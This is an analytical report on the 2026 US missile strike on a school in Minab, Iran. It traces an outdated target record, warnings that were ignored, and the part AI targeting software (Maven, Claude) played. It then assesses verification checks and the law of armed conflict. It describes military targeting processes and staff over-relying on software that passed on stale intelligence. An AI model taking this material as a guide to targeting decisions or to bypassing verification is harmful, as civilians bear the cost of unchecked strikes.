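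This order of work was reasonable. A launcher can move within hours, and missing one could lead to American deaths. A fixed, low-priority building can safely be checked later, as long as it isn't struck before then. The mistake was to leave unchecked buildings on the list for the first day.

According to CNN's sources, both the military's target database (MIDB) and its planned replacement (MARS) contained notices that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Common Dreams, summarising the same report, writes that senior officials received messages about the age of the intelligence. They bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Cohen writes that two of the sources said the officials did so for "expediency", while The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this explanation to all three.

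If the account is accurate, senior commanders knew that they were relying on old records in general, but this doesn't mean that anyone knew about the school. A commander who sees a notice covering thousands of Iranian records can infer that some are probably wrong, but not which ones. A specific warning, such as "an analyst reported in 2019 that this building is a school", would have been much harder to ignore. That warning was in the unlinked tool and the general one was in the databases, and apparently nobody saw them together.

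The sources' explanation also deserves some caution. The sources are anonymous, and people in the intelligence agencies have an interest in showing that they had warned the commanders. The commanders have not given their side in public.

In the last documented step, officers at Central Command drew up the strike coordinates from the DIA's data, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times. In March, investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached Central Command or whether the DIA had anything newer. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers would normally look over each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before such a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for a computer vision check that compares old and new images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one. A reviewer who sees only the latest image has no obvious anomaly to report.

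It is not publicly known who approved the target. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that approval usually rests with a three-star commander and can go higher for sensitive targets. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site. According to Erfan's summary, Central Command's team of such specialists had shrunk from ten people to one.

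The military also passed up a chance to trace the error afterwards. Damage assessment after a major strike normally ends with a third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it, and that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The second point agrees with the press accounts that the problem began long before the war.

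### What part did AI play?

In the first days after the strike, many critics blamed AI. The Pentagon and Anthropic were in a public dispute over military uses of Claude, and reports had just described Maven's role in the campaign. Two accounts in March suggested that AI was not to blame.

The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs caused the error. Officials thought this unlikely and described the mistake as a common human error, though sometimes a devastating one. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed those who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They said the Minab compound was a deliberate target, most likely from a list the United States had built over decades. The former official who spoke to the Washington Post also said he would be surprised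 if the site had not already been on a list, and warned against concluding too quickly that Maven was involved.

This is good evidence about where the label came from, but weaker evidence about what happened next. Albergotti's account of how the compound was selected relies on former military leaders who know how the United States usually chooses targets, so it describes what would normally have happened. Less than two weeks after the strike, the officials who spoke to The New York Times had seen only preliminary findings.

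Accounts of the strike changed in September, when Bloomberg published an investigation citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), an explainer for The New Indian Express, lists the failures these sources described: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to EconoTimes, the sources said that Maven recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes.

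Erfan's summary adds that some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, which it did not do. This claim is important, but its public source is weak. The newsletter asks readers to buy subscriptions to help it continue "holding MAGA accountable", meaning Trump's political movement, and its headline says the Pentagon blames AI, although the text presents AI as one of three failures. The claim fits EconoTimes's more sober account of misplaced confidence, but both derive from Bloomberg, so they count as one source.

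Palantir told Bloomberg that identifying "intelligence deficiencies" was not its responsibility and that there was no evidence its software was at fault, but after the strike it helped add functions that look for such deficiencies. The change does not prove that the earlier version malfunctioned, because a program that was never built to check the age of a label works as designed when it passes on an old one. But if officers believed that the software did check, they and Palantir were each leaving the job to the other, much as military planners in 1999 assumed that the CIA had verified the Belgrade site. In the terms used for automation bias, this would be an error of omission.

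CNN's sources said that the databases already carried warnings about the age of Iranian records, which is hard to reconcile with the September accounts. It is unclear why anyone would then have waited for Maven to raise a warning. Perhaps the warnings were lost when Maven imported the records, so officers working in Maven did not see them. The New Arab complicates this explanation by placing the alerts inside the Pentagon's "target-development platform", which it does not name. Different people may also have been involved, with senior commanders ignoring the warnings and junior staff trusting the software. Maven's design contributed directly to the error if the warnings were lost on import, but much less if they appeared on the screen and commanders ignored them.

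It is also unclear what Bloomberg's sources meant by "recommended", since Maven could have copied the site from the old list. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but does not say whether the school was one of them. The New York Times says that Claude does not create targets directly. No public account shows that a language model or an image-recognition model first classified the school as a military site.

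A middle position is that people made the error and software turned it into a missile strike faster. Albergotti comes close to this view. He rejects the idea that AI caused the strike and argues that a system able to search public information might have prevented it, but he also warns that automation increases the number of possible strikes and could therefore "make deadly errors at scale". Chennamkulath similarly treats the case as a lesson in the risks of speeding up targeting, though he describes the root problem as a record that nobody had adequately updated.

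Much of the public argument has been about whether AI or people were to blame, but the two sides are often answering different questions. Albergotti's sources explain who mislabelled the school and Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught the mistake in the last weeks before the strike, so both accounts can be right.

### Would the strike have happened anyway?

One way to weigh the explanations is to change one condition at a time and ask whether the missiles would still have hit the school.

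With a current record, the missiles almost certainly would not have been aimed at the school. Military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list. This explanation also has the strongest evidence, because the satellite images are public and the March and September accounts agree that the record was out of date. But a correction would have helped only if it reached the copy that Central Command was using, and investigators initially did not know whether the DIA had newer information that never reached it. Missiles aimed at the base next door could also still have injured children, though it is hard to see how they would have brought down the whole school.

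The 2019 note would have been enough if someone had entered it in the official database. That would have taken perhaps a few minutes and no new technology. It would also have helped everyone who later used the record, whether they were planning on paper or using a program to rank a thousand sites.

Whether more time would have led the military to catch the error depends on how people would have used it. The military had about seven years after the analyst's note, and several reviews in that period changed nothing. Delaying the war by a month might have added just one more such review. But by February 2026 analysts were updating records in order of priority, and CNN reported that they ran out of time before they reached the school. They would probably have reached it with a few more weeks of work, and an image from December 2025 already showed people apparently playing in the yard.

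The commanders could have struck only the targets with up-to-date records, which would have given the same protection without delaying the war. The shortage of time was therefore partly their own choice.

Iran closed its schools at 10.15 that morning, so a short delay might have saved most of the children even if no one had discovered the targeting error. If the missiles had struck a day later, the record would have been just as wrong, but the classrooms would probably have been empty. The number of deaths is therefore a poor measure of how bad the error was, and the same error at an empty school might never have prompted an inquiry.

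The label would have been wrong even without Maven, so in that sense the software was not the origin of the error. An officer could have taken the building from the old list and written out the coordinates by hand, as planners did long before Maven existed. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that mistakes of this kind can happen without AI.

Maven could still have made the strike more likely by letting the military prepare so many targets at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts had time to refresh 400 records before the war, starting with the most important. If planners working without Maven could have prepared only 400 targets for the first day, all of them could have had fresh records. With Maven they could prepare 1,000, and 600 of those would have gone forward unchecked. Without changing any labels, the software would have put a low-priority building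 on the first morning's target list when it would otherwise have been targeted later in the war or not at all.

This argument assumes that commanders would have accepted a smaller first wave, but they might have assigned more people to the job instead. The targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war had more than 2,000 people, and a staff that size could perhaps have prepared 1,000 Iranian targets by hand. It is unclear whether they would have noticed the school. More people would have handled the file, but in Belgrade that did not prevent the mistake.

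The claim about overconfidence needs a different comparison, in which Central Command still had Maven but everyone there knew it would not detect old intelligence. Some staff would presumably have checked more records themselves, and one of them might have opened a recent image of Minab. But CNN's sources say that senior commanders already knew the records were out of date and went ahead. Overconfidence in Maven is not needed to explain that decision, and a more sceptical junior officer would have faced the same pressure to deliver targets.

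Together, the tests suggest that the outdated record was the most important cause, followed by the decision to use records that had not been refreshed. AI plausibly contributed, especially by making a faster pace possible, but the public evidence does not show that the school would have been spared without it. Maven's logs could considerably reduce this uncertainty. They should show whether the software raised the site's priority or merely imported it, whether the databases' warnings appeared beside the entry, and how long the approving officer had the file open.

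## Checks that can catch an outdated record

By February 2026, satellite images, an analyst's note and public maps contained evidence that the Minab building was a school. A routine check against any of these could have kept the building off the strike list if somebody had acted on the result. Some checks take far more resources than others, and each misses some kinds of error.

### Expiry dates that warn or block

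An expiry date is the easiest check to run, because the software needs no information about the building itself. It compares today's date with the date when somebody last established what the building was for, and flags the record if the gap exceeds a limit, whether or not the label is wrong.

Rearranging the formula for ageing records, P(outdated) = 1 − e^(−rt), gives a way to set the limit:

t = −ln(1 − p) ÷ r

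Here *p* is the highest risk of an outdated label that the force will accept, and *r* is the share of sites that change use each year. The table uses a *p* of 5% and the same invented rates as before.

| Sites changing use each year | Time until the risk reaches 5% | Rechecks a year for 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.1 years | 1,950 |
| 3% | 1.7 years | 5,850 |
| 5% | 1.0 year | 9,750 |

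If a recheck takes two hours, the first row works out to about two full-time analysts and the last row to about eleven. Setting the same limit for every record would waste much of this effort, because a refinery can go longer between checks than an office block in a growing town.

When a record expires, the software can warn the user or keep the record off a strike list. Warnings are easy to ignore, and senior officials reportedly ignored them before the Minab strike. One of CNN's sources, quoted by The New Arab, said afterwards that "it was obviously old info," which suggests the record's age was easy to see once someone looked.

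A block forces someone to recheck an expired record, but it can delay an operation. If 600 of the 1,000 targets for a first day have expired records and each takes two hours to recheck, twenty analysts would need five 12-hour shifts. Commanders would probably insist on an override for urgent targets such as missile launchers. The override should apply to one target at a time and record who used it, because a single button that clears the whole list would make the block as easy to ignore as a warning.

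Expiry dates could also prompt vetting, since a commander would automatically have a reason to doubt a label whose date had passed. But the check fails if staff renew the date without checking again how the building is used. It also cannot detect a label that was wrong from the start, as in the Belgrade target file, which was only weeks old when the bomber took off.

### Comparing new images with old ones

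Nobody can look at every satellite image. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Automated comparison narrows the work to places where something visible has changed. A typical program works in five steps:

1. It selects two images of the site, preferably from the same season and time of day, so that leaves and shadows look similar.
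2. It aligns them, so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground in both. Even a small shift can make every roof edge look like a change.
3. It corrects for differences in brightness, haze and colour.
4. A neural network converts each image into a grid of numbers that describe shapes and textures, and compares the two grids. This works better than comparing raw colours, because a wet roof and a dry one have different colours but the same shape.
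5. It gives each patch a score for change, discards scores below a threshold, and sends the remaining patches to an analyst.

The comparison takes seconds or minutes, but getting a new image can take days if clouds cover the site or the satellites are needed for more urgent work.

Programs are good at finding new and demolished buildings. LEVIR-CD, a common public test, has 637 pairs of images taken 5 to 14 years apart. Bandara and Patel, in *A Transformer-Based Siamese Network for Change Detection* (2022), reported that about 92% of the pixels their program marked as changed had changed, and that it found about 89% of all the changed pixels. Newer programs have probably improved on this. But the test covers only construction and demolition, so if a school moved into an existing storehouse, the correct answer would be "no change".

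Recognising a building's use is harder. *Functional Map of the World* (2018), by Christie and colleagues, is the best-known public test. It has more than a million images in 62 categories of place, including schools, hospitals and military facilities. By 2022, a model called SatMAE correctly categorised about 78% of the images. That average includes places with a distinctive shape, such as wind farms, so it doesn't measure how often a model would recognise a school. A school in a former military building, inside the outer wall of a base, would presumably be among the hardest cases.

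By 2024, Maven's computer vision could detect a build-up of military equipment, which may indicate a new base. A change from military to civilian use is harder to see. The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels about 30 centimetres across, so a child in a playground fills only one or two. To compensate, analysts can collect images at different hours over several weeks and look for crowds at the start and end of the school day. A single image taken on a Friday, when Iranian schools are closed, would show an empty yard.

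The choice of the older image matters too. The seven-year-old images reportedly used for the Minab strike and an image from 2025 would both have shown a school, so a program comparing them might have reported little change. To catch the error, the program would have needed the image on which the original label was based, from 2013 or earlier. A target record should therefore keep that image permanently, even after newer ones replace it for measuring coordinates.

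Even a poor comparison program could save a lot of work. Suppose that seven of 1,000 records describe military sites that have become civilian. The program flags 300 records because something about the sites looks different, and those 300 include six of the seven. At half an hour each, analysts need 150 hours to examine the flagged sites instead of 500 hours to examine them all. However, they have to stay alert while finding only one error in about every 50 sites, and the seventh record now looks more reliable because the program didn't flag it.

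### Civilian maps and school registers

A civilian map can identify what a building is used for, which an image does not. Software could take the target's coordinates, search the map for schools, hospitals and similar places within, say, 100 metres, and send any match to an analyst. Some targeting experts hope for an automatic check of this kind against services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder.

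A check against other maps would very probably have caught the Minab error. The news organisation ProPublica, citing visual investigations, reports that maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013. The wall between the school and the base was built later, so the school may have opened while the two still shared a compound. If so, maps showed evidence of civilian use before satellite images did.

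The search takes seconds per site, and analysts spend most of the time examining the matches. If 100 of 1,000 targets have a school nearby and each match takes ten minutes, analysts need about 17 hours. Many matches will be real military sites with a school next door. In Minab, a search around the naval base would have found the school, and an analyst would then have had to work out which building was which.

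The same check would have failed in Belgrade, where the officer's maps did not show the Chinese embassy at its new address. Public maps often lack detail in poor or closed countries, and they go out of date. An enemy could also label a weapons depot as a school. A match should therefore pause a strike until somebody has examined it, but it should not automatically protect the site. The lack of a match should never count as evidence that a building is military.

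Searching an outside service for 1,000 planned targets could also reveal the plan. A military can avoid this by downloading the map of the whole country and searching its own copy, though the copy needs regular updates.

An official school register is often more complete than a map, but it may list only addresses. Staff would have to convert these into coordinates, the step that went wrong in Belgrade. A register is therefore safer for raising questions, such as whether there is a school on a given street, than for determining exact positions.

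### Linking the databases

The 2019 note about Minab was in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Linking the two would let software match each analyst's observation to the target record for the same location and pause that record if the observation is newer than its label. The software should do this for any observed change to the site, even if the analyst hasn't named a new use. If the 2019 note mentioned only new walls, a search for the word "school" would have missed it.

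A check takes almost no time once the link exists, but building the link can take years, as the repeated delays to MIDB's replacement show. Some of the obstacles are organizational. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office found duplicated work across the military services and restrictive data rules in the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its forces, CSIS reports. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws in the target databases, a Defense Intelligence Agency spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of the agency's analysts and did not address the flaws directly, according to The Decoder.

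A link can only pass on what somebody has noticed. A useful note can also get lost among hundreds of trivial ones, or be attached to the wrong building if the analyst marked the centre of a compound. If new notes automatically overwrote old labels, a mistaken note could remove a real target or turn a civilian building into one. Pausing the entry until a person has compared the note with the label is slower but safer.

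### Review by civilian-harm specialists

Civilian-harm specialists study the people who live and work around a target, while most other reviewers look for its military value. Former staff told ProPublica that, under the Pentagon's earlier system, these specialists would have begun work on Iran months before the war, mapping where civilians lived and moved, and checking and updating the no-strike list. This work could catch errors that aren't visible in an image, because a specialist can read local news, search business listings or ask an aid organisation.

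It is also the slowest check and the hardest to expand quickly. The case for using it rests partly on how common misidentification is. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. The researchers also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often.

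The Pentagon adopted a plan for this work in August 2022 and opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence the following year. Most of the staff left in 2025. The centre's figures come mainly from an unpublished Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

| Group | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
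| All civilian-harm staff | About 166 hired (Crootof) or 200 assigned (ProPublica) | About 90% of the programme gone (ProPublica) |
| Center of Excellence | 40 in January 2025 (The Intercept) | 9 by the end of 2025 |
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1, plus "a handful" brought back for the Iran war (ProPublica) |

ProPublica reports that the centre previously had roughly 30 staff. The figure of 40 includes contractors, which may explain the difference. Defence officials told The Intercept that the nine who remained in July were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

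The Pentagon's inspector general examined the programme in a report dated 13 May 2026 (DoD OIG, 2026). The 2022 plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. Progress then stalled, and the department had fully met none of the objectives by the deadline. The Joint Staff disputed this finding because the programme's steering committee had counted one objective as complete in December 2024.

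No formal decision ended the programme. The acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army proposed deep cuts in February 2025, and as of April 2026 Hegseth had not announced whether he accepted them, but officials acted as though he had. The Army stopped funding a database of civilian harm that was on track for first use in October 2025. It also stopped paying instructors for red teams, groups that challenge a plan's assumptions, which the 2022 plan had included partly to prevent mistaken target identification. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but listed the recommendation as unresolved because the under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed one.

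The cuts removed people whose job included checking the no-strike list, but it is uncertain whether they would have found the school. Former staff told ProPublica that the programme could have made a difference in Iran, but they have an interest in its reputation. The centre was working throughout 2024, when officials were already developing Iranian targets, and the record stayed wrong. The programme was also young, and fourteen parts of the department told the inspector general that they had struggled to hire qualified people even before the cuts. Critics of the programme argue that the laws of war and existing procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders too hesitant. The Minab strike is evidence against the first claim, because the existing procedures did not work.

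A larger staff helps only if commanders listen to it. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's team would have sidelined even a fully funded centre.

### What changed in Maven after the strike

The public accounts of the functions Palantir added to flag inconsistent intelligence trace back to Bloomberg's September investigation. They leave out key details, such as whether the functions search outside sources and whether a flag blocks an entry or only marks it. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a new focus on civilian protection in the company's message to Washington. This suggests that Palantir sees a market for such features, but it isn't evidence that they work.

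After the Los Angeles Times reported on the unlinked databases, the Pentagon also announced an initiative on AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The Decoder describes it as a move towards the automated checks that targeting experts want. An agent could in principle open each old record, order an image comparison, search a map and write a note for an analyst. Maven could probably support this, since Palantir described in March 2026 how Maven could take in detections from another company's AI and pass them to its own agents, according to CSIS.

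The reduced civilian-protection centre helped to develop a Maven tool that gives commands a fuller picture of the civilians in an area. A defence official told The Intercept that the tool provided a "better layer of protection". The centre also built a prototype assistant on the Army's AI platform, AskSage. In one Army exercise, the assistant cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97%, which would reduce a ten-hour job to 18 minutes. The published description gives no error rate.

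Maven has spread quickly. On 9 March 2026, nine days after the strike, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a programme of record, with a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. CSIS reports that every military service uses it, as do NATO allies, and that the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 budget. Any check built into Maven, whether useful or faulty, would therefore reach most American targeting staff at once.

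### Would more AI catch these errors?

The argument for more AI starts with the analysts, who ran out of time before they reached the Minab record. A program can check every record overnight, so it does not have to leave low-priority buildings until last. Albergotti suggests that a system with access to public information might have prevented the strike, which is plausible because the school appeared on maps and in business listings.

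AI also frees up time that people could spend on checking. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks, the work per strike fell from four hours to about 14 seconds. Sankar has a commercial interest in such claims, but if the figures are even roughly right, a tenth of the saved time would allow about 24 minutes of checking per target.

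Commanders may spend the time AI saves on more strikes instead of on checking records, and the number of unchecked records could then stay the same or grow. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale" with military victory.

Crootof objects that AI magnifies bad data and adds automation bias. Some Central Command staff reportedly already trusted Maven too much. A checking function would give them another output to trust, and they may treat the lack of a flag as proof that a record is accurate.

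This can make the checker harmful, depending on how good the human reviewers were without it. Suppose they would catch 40% of wrong labels on their own, but with the checker they look less carefully and catch only 10% of the wrong labels it doesn't flag. The total caught rises to 55% if the checker flags half of the wrong labels, but falls to 28% if it flags a fifth. The checker has to flag at least a third of them to keep the total from falling below 40%.

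With only 86 seconds per target, reviewers might catch 5% of the errors on their own. A checker that caught 20% would then be an improvement even if people stopped looking. The objection is therefore strong for a well-staffed team with time to think, but weaker for the opening day of a war.

Incomplete data is harder to guard against. If two independent checkers each miss 20% of errors, only 4% get past both. If both rely on the same target database, the figure stays near 20%. A language model that reread the Minab folder would have found a military label and an old image, and might have judged them consistent. Given a civilian map and the 2019 note as well, the same model would have had a good chance of finding the school.

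More AI is probably worth having if it brings in outside sources and can pause a target but not approve one. Crootof notes that the 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm included instructions to use AI tools, so the Pentagon doesn't have to choose between software and specialists. It could test Maven's new functions by running them on the Iranian target records as they stood the day before the war, then counting how many civilian sites they flag and checking whether the school is one of them.

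## What the law of armed conflict requires before an attack

The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to make all "feasible" checks of what a target is before striking it. Much of the legal argument about Minab depends on which checks count as feasible.

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Iran signed it on 12 December 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. None of the three is therefore bound by the treaty itself. Many of its rules also belong to customary international law, which grows out of what states generally do and accept as a legal duty, and which binds countries outside the treaty as well. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, takes the view that the bans on attacking civilians and civilian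 objects bind all three countries. Boothby is a former senior lawyer in Britain's Royal Air Force. Washington also accepts the duty to take precautions as custom, according to Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*

### The rules, applied to one building

Article 48 of the Protocol sets out the basic rule of distinction. The parties to a war must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack and bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective.

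Article 52 sets two conditions for an object to count as a military objective. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in "the circumstances ruling at the time". A storehouse of spare parts for warships would probably meet both conditions during a naval war. If the navy moved out and had no plans to return, the empty building would probably fail both, and it would certainly fail once a school moved in.

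The phrase "ruling at the time" matters most for outdated records. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) reads it as requiring attackers to assess the object as it is now. Even perfect evidence that a building was a naval storehouse in 2013 does not show that it is a military objective in 2026.

Article 52 also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a place normally used by civilians, such as a school, is not contributing to military action. This presumption does little to protect a school that the target database lists as a storehouse, because an officer who trusts the label has no doubt. It helps only once someone notices a sign that the label may be wrong, such as a playground.

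Article 57 applies even to an officer who feels certain that a target is military. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, which can include changing the time of the attack. In all military operations, forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians.

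Even after a target is approved, an attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military. The officer who telephoned Naples before the Belgrade bombing may not have made this apparent, since the people who took the calls recalled hearing that the building was still a legitimate target. A warning that the building was an embassy would easily have met the test.

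How the duty to cancel applies to Minab depends on facts the Pentagon has not released. Boothby suggests that the inquiry examine whether the missile carried a camera, and whether its pictures would have led an attentive operator to divert it. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and the next. If the ship fired them as one salvo, as their arrival in quick succession suggests, there was probably no time to reassess it.

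Proportionality, in articles 51 and 57, forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Suppose a civilian site is wrongly labeled a naval storehouse, and planners expect no civilian deaths and a modest advantage from destroying it. The attack passes this test because the estimate of zero deaths relies on the same wrong label as the decision to attack. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, concludes that proportionality is not at issue at Minab, since the mistake left planners with no civilian harm to weigh. According to Just Security, the better question is whether planners took adequate precautions before they made the estimate, but verification is the central issue on either view.

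### How much doubt the US manual allows

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, the official legal guidance for US forces, has reversed its position on doubt about whether a target is civilian. The 2015 edition asserted that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". According to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the manual's lawyers worried that such a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and encourage defenders to mix military sites with civilian ones.

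In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, called this a "legal duty" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. The manual gives a civilian school as an example of a protected object.

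Under the manual, an officer who still has some doubt about a target may attack if the officer decides in good faith on the information available, takes feasible precautions to verify the target, and meets the other duties to reduce harm to civilians. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, explains in the academy's law-of-war journal, Articles of War, that no single percentage separates lawful from unlawful uncertainty. In his account, the acceptable level of uncertainty rises with the value of the target and falls with the danger a mistake would pose to civilians.

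Once its age was taken into account, the storehouse's label had a 57% chance of being right. A commander might reasonably accept those odds for a missile launcher about to fire at a crowded ship, but they are hard to justify for a storehouse in a town when an analyst could look at a new image first.

Some military lawyers think the revised manual goes too far. In Articles of War, Boothby endorses an objection by Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts that the manual tells soldiers to treat their whole surroundings as civilian, whereas the Protocol presumes civilian status only in cases of doubt. Britain applies that presumption only when the doubt is substantial. Geoffrey Corn, a former senior law-of-war adviser to the US Army, wrote in Articles of War that the manual also leaves unclear whether a commander who acts in good faith but unreasonably has broken the law. These disputes matter less for the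 storehouse than for a person seen digging beside a road, because a database entry listing a building as a storehouse is information indicating a military objective. The wrong label is therefore enough to displace the manual's presumption as well.

### What a commander could reasonably have known

A tribunal judges an attack from the position of the person who decided on it, using the information available at the time. In the Galić case of 2003, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether someone in the attacker's circumstances could reasonably believe that the potential target was a combatant. A manual on air and missile warfare by a group of experts uses a similar test, based on how much doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back. Without such a standard, every wrong result would count as a violation, and commanders could not lawfully act on incomplete information,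 which is often all they have.

The standard could also encourage commanders to stay ignorant, since if only the information on the screen counted, they could reduce their legal risk by not asking for more. Boothby therefore thinks that decision-makers must consider all relevant information that is *reasonably* available, a qualifier missing from the US manual. Attackers must also look for this information, because article 57 requires them to verify their targets.

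An attack based on an honest mistake can still be lawful, depending on how the mistake came about. Suppose a force checks last week's images, searches a school register and watches a storehouse for several days. A school then moves in the night before the attack, and nobody could reasonably have found out. The attack would kill children without breaching the duty to take precautions. Kumar notes that under the US manual, a mistake or accident is not enough by itself to show a breach.

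Lawyers disagree on whether attacking a civilian site by mistake breaches the rule of distinction. Rona doubts that the Minab strike did, assuming the attackers sincerely believed the school was part of the base. Just Security calls the strike a violation on its face, because the target must actually be a military objective, but adds that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that it is one. Boothby writes that the attack appears to have breached the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects. All three also examine the duty to take precautions, where the attackers' sincerity matters much less.

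The legal assessment also depends on whose knowledge counts. An analyst had recorded the change at the Minab site in 2019, but the note apparently never reached the people who planned the strike. Even if a planner who could not see the note acted reasonably, the United States may not have. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) cites a report from the Yugoslavia tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing, under which commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets. Kumar quotes commentators who argue that the duty to obtain information can reach the highest levels of command, because senior officers can order measures that junior ones cannot. Connecting two databases is one such measure.

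### The case against the Minab strike

The argument that the strike broke the law has four premises: the building was civilian, checks could have shown this, those checks were feasible in a planned attack, and the military did not carry them out.

The evidence that the school was a civilian object is very strong. It shared an outer wall with the base, and some pupils' fathers worked there, but neither fact meets the two-part test for a military objective, since teaching the children of base personnel contributes nothing to military action. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) found that nobody had presented evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds. "Or near" goes too far because the naval base was next door, but no evidence of military use inside the school has emerged.

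A better reply is that Iran shares some of the blame. Article 58 requires governments to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations, including by trying to move them away from military objectives. Boothby says the school's location appears to be a "clear breach" of that duty. That judgment may be too firm, because the article requires action only "to the maximum extent feasible", and the Pentagon also runs schools on military bases. Under article 51, even a breach by Iran would not release the attacker from its duties to civilians.

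The second premise is nearly as well supported. Völkerrechtsblog cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who argues that if journalists could identify the school from open sources, the military very probably could too. An attacker has to verify each target, including those that look ordinary, and analysts can compare coordinates with a map without suspecting an error. The error was easier for journalists to notice because they knew in hindsight which building to examine, while analysts had thousands of records and no sign that this one was special.

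Feasibility is more open to argument. In a commentary on the US manual, Boothby accepts its definition of "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances, both humanitarian and military. According to the manual, soldiers under fire may have to respond at once, while a planned attack may allow time to gather more information. The school was a fixed target on the first day of a war, and the United States chose when that war began. Boothby writes that the long military build-up gave planners "every incentive and opportunity" to choose targets with great care. Just Security adds that the site was not in an area closed to observation.

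Opinio Juris suggests that the military thought regular checks were practicable. It cites a former DIA analyst who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The analyst also said that staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. The rule shows that the agency thought it should recheck targets, but the backlog suggests that it lacked the staff to do so. An army may also set stricter rules than the law requires, so missing an internal deadline is not automatically illegal.

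The best defence on this premise is that analysts had too many records and sensibly started with the launchers that could kill American troops. Some former senior law-of-war advisers to the Army want critics to give such considerations more weight. In Just Security, they objected that a public letter criticising the strike paid no attention to "the operational context and targeting rationale". Corn was one of these advisers, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *International law experts discuss possible violations of international law in war* (2026).

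The shortage of analysts does not explain why an unchecked building stayed on the first day's list. Checking an existing image or a downloaded map would not have alerted Iran. The defence would be much stronger if the Pentagon showed that this building had to be hit that morning, but no such reason is public.

The fourth premise rests on the weakest evidence. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior officials were warned that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted" and put the targets on a strike list anyway. But the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and Rona acknowledges that nobody outside knows whether someone inspected the site visually. A reviewer may have looked at a recent image and mistaken the football pitch for part of a barracks. The manual does not treat such a poor judgement as a violation by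 itself. Anyone making this defence would still have to explain why it was not feasible to check more than a single ambiguous image, given that there were weeks to prepare and the school was on public maps.

From the public evidence, we can therefore conclude fairly confidently that the United States breached the duty to verify. Rona says the attack "almost certainly" did so. In an April letter in Just Security, more than 100 US-based experts wrote that the strike "likely violates international humanitarian law", another name for the law of armed conflict. According to Kumar, Schmitt signed the letter, although he has long argued that forces may sometimes attack despite doubt. The former Army advisers' objection is a reason to wait for the operational record before calling the breach certain, but it gives no operational reason for leaving the target unchecked.

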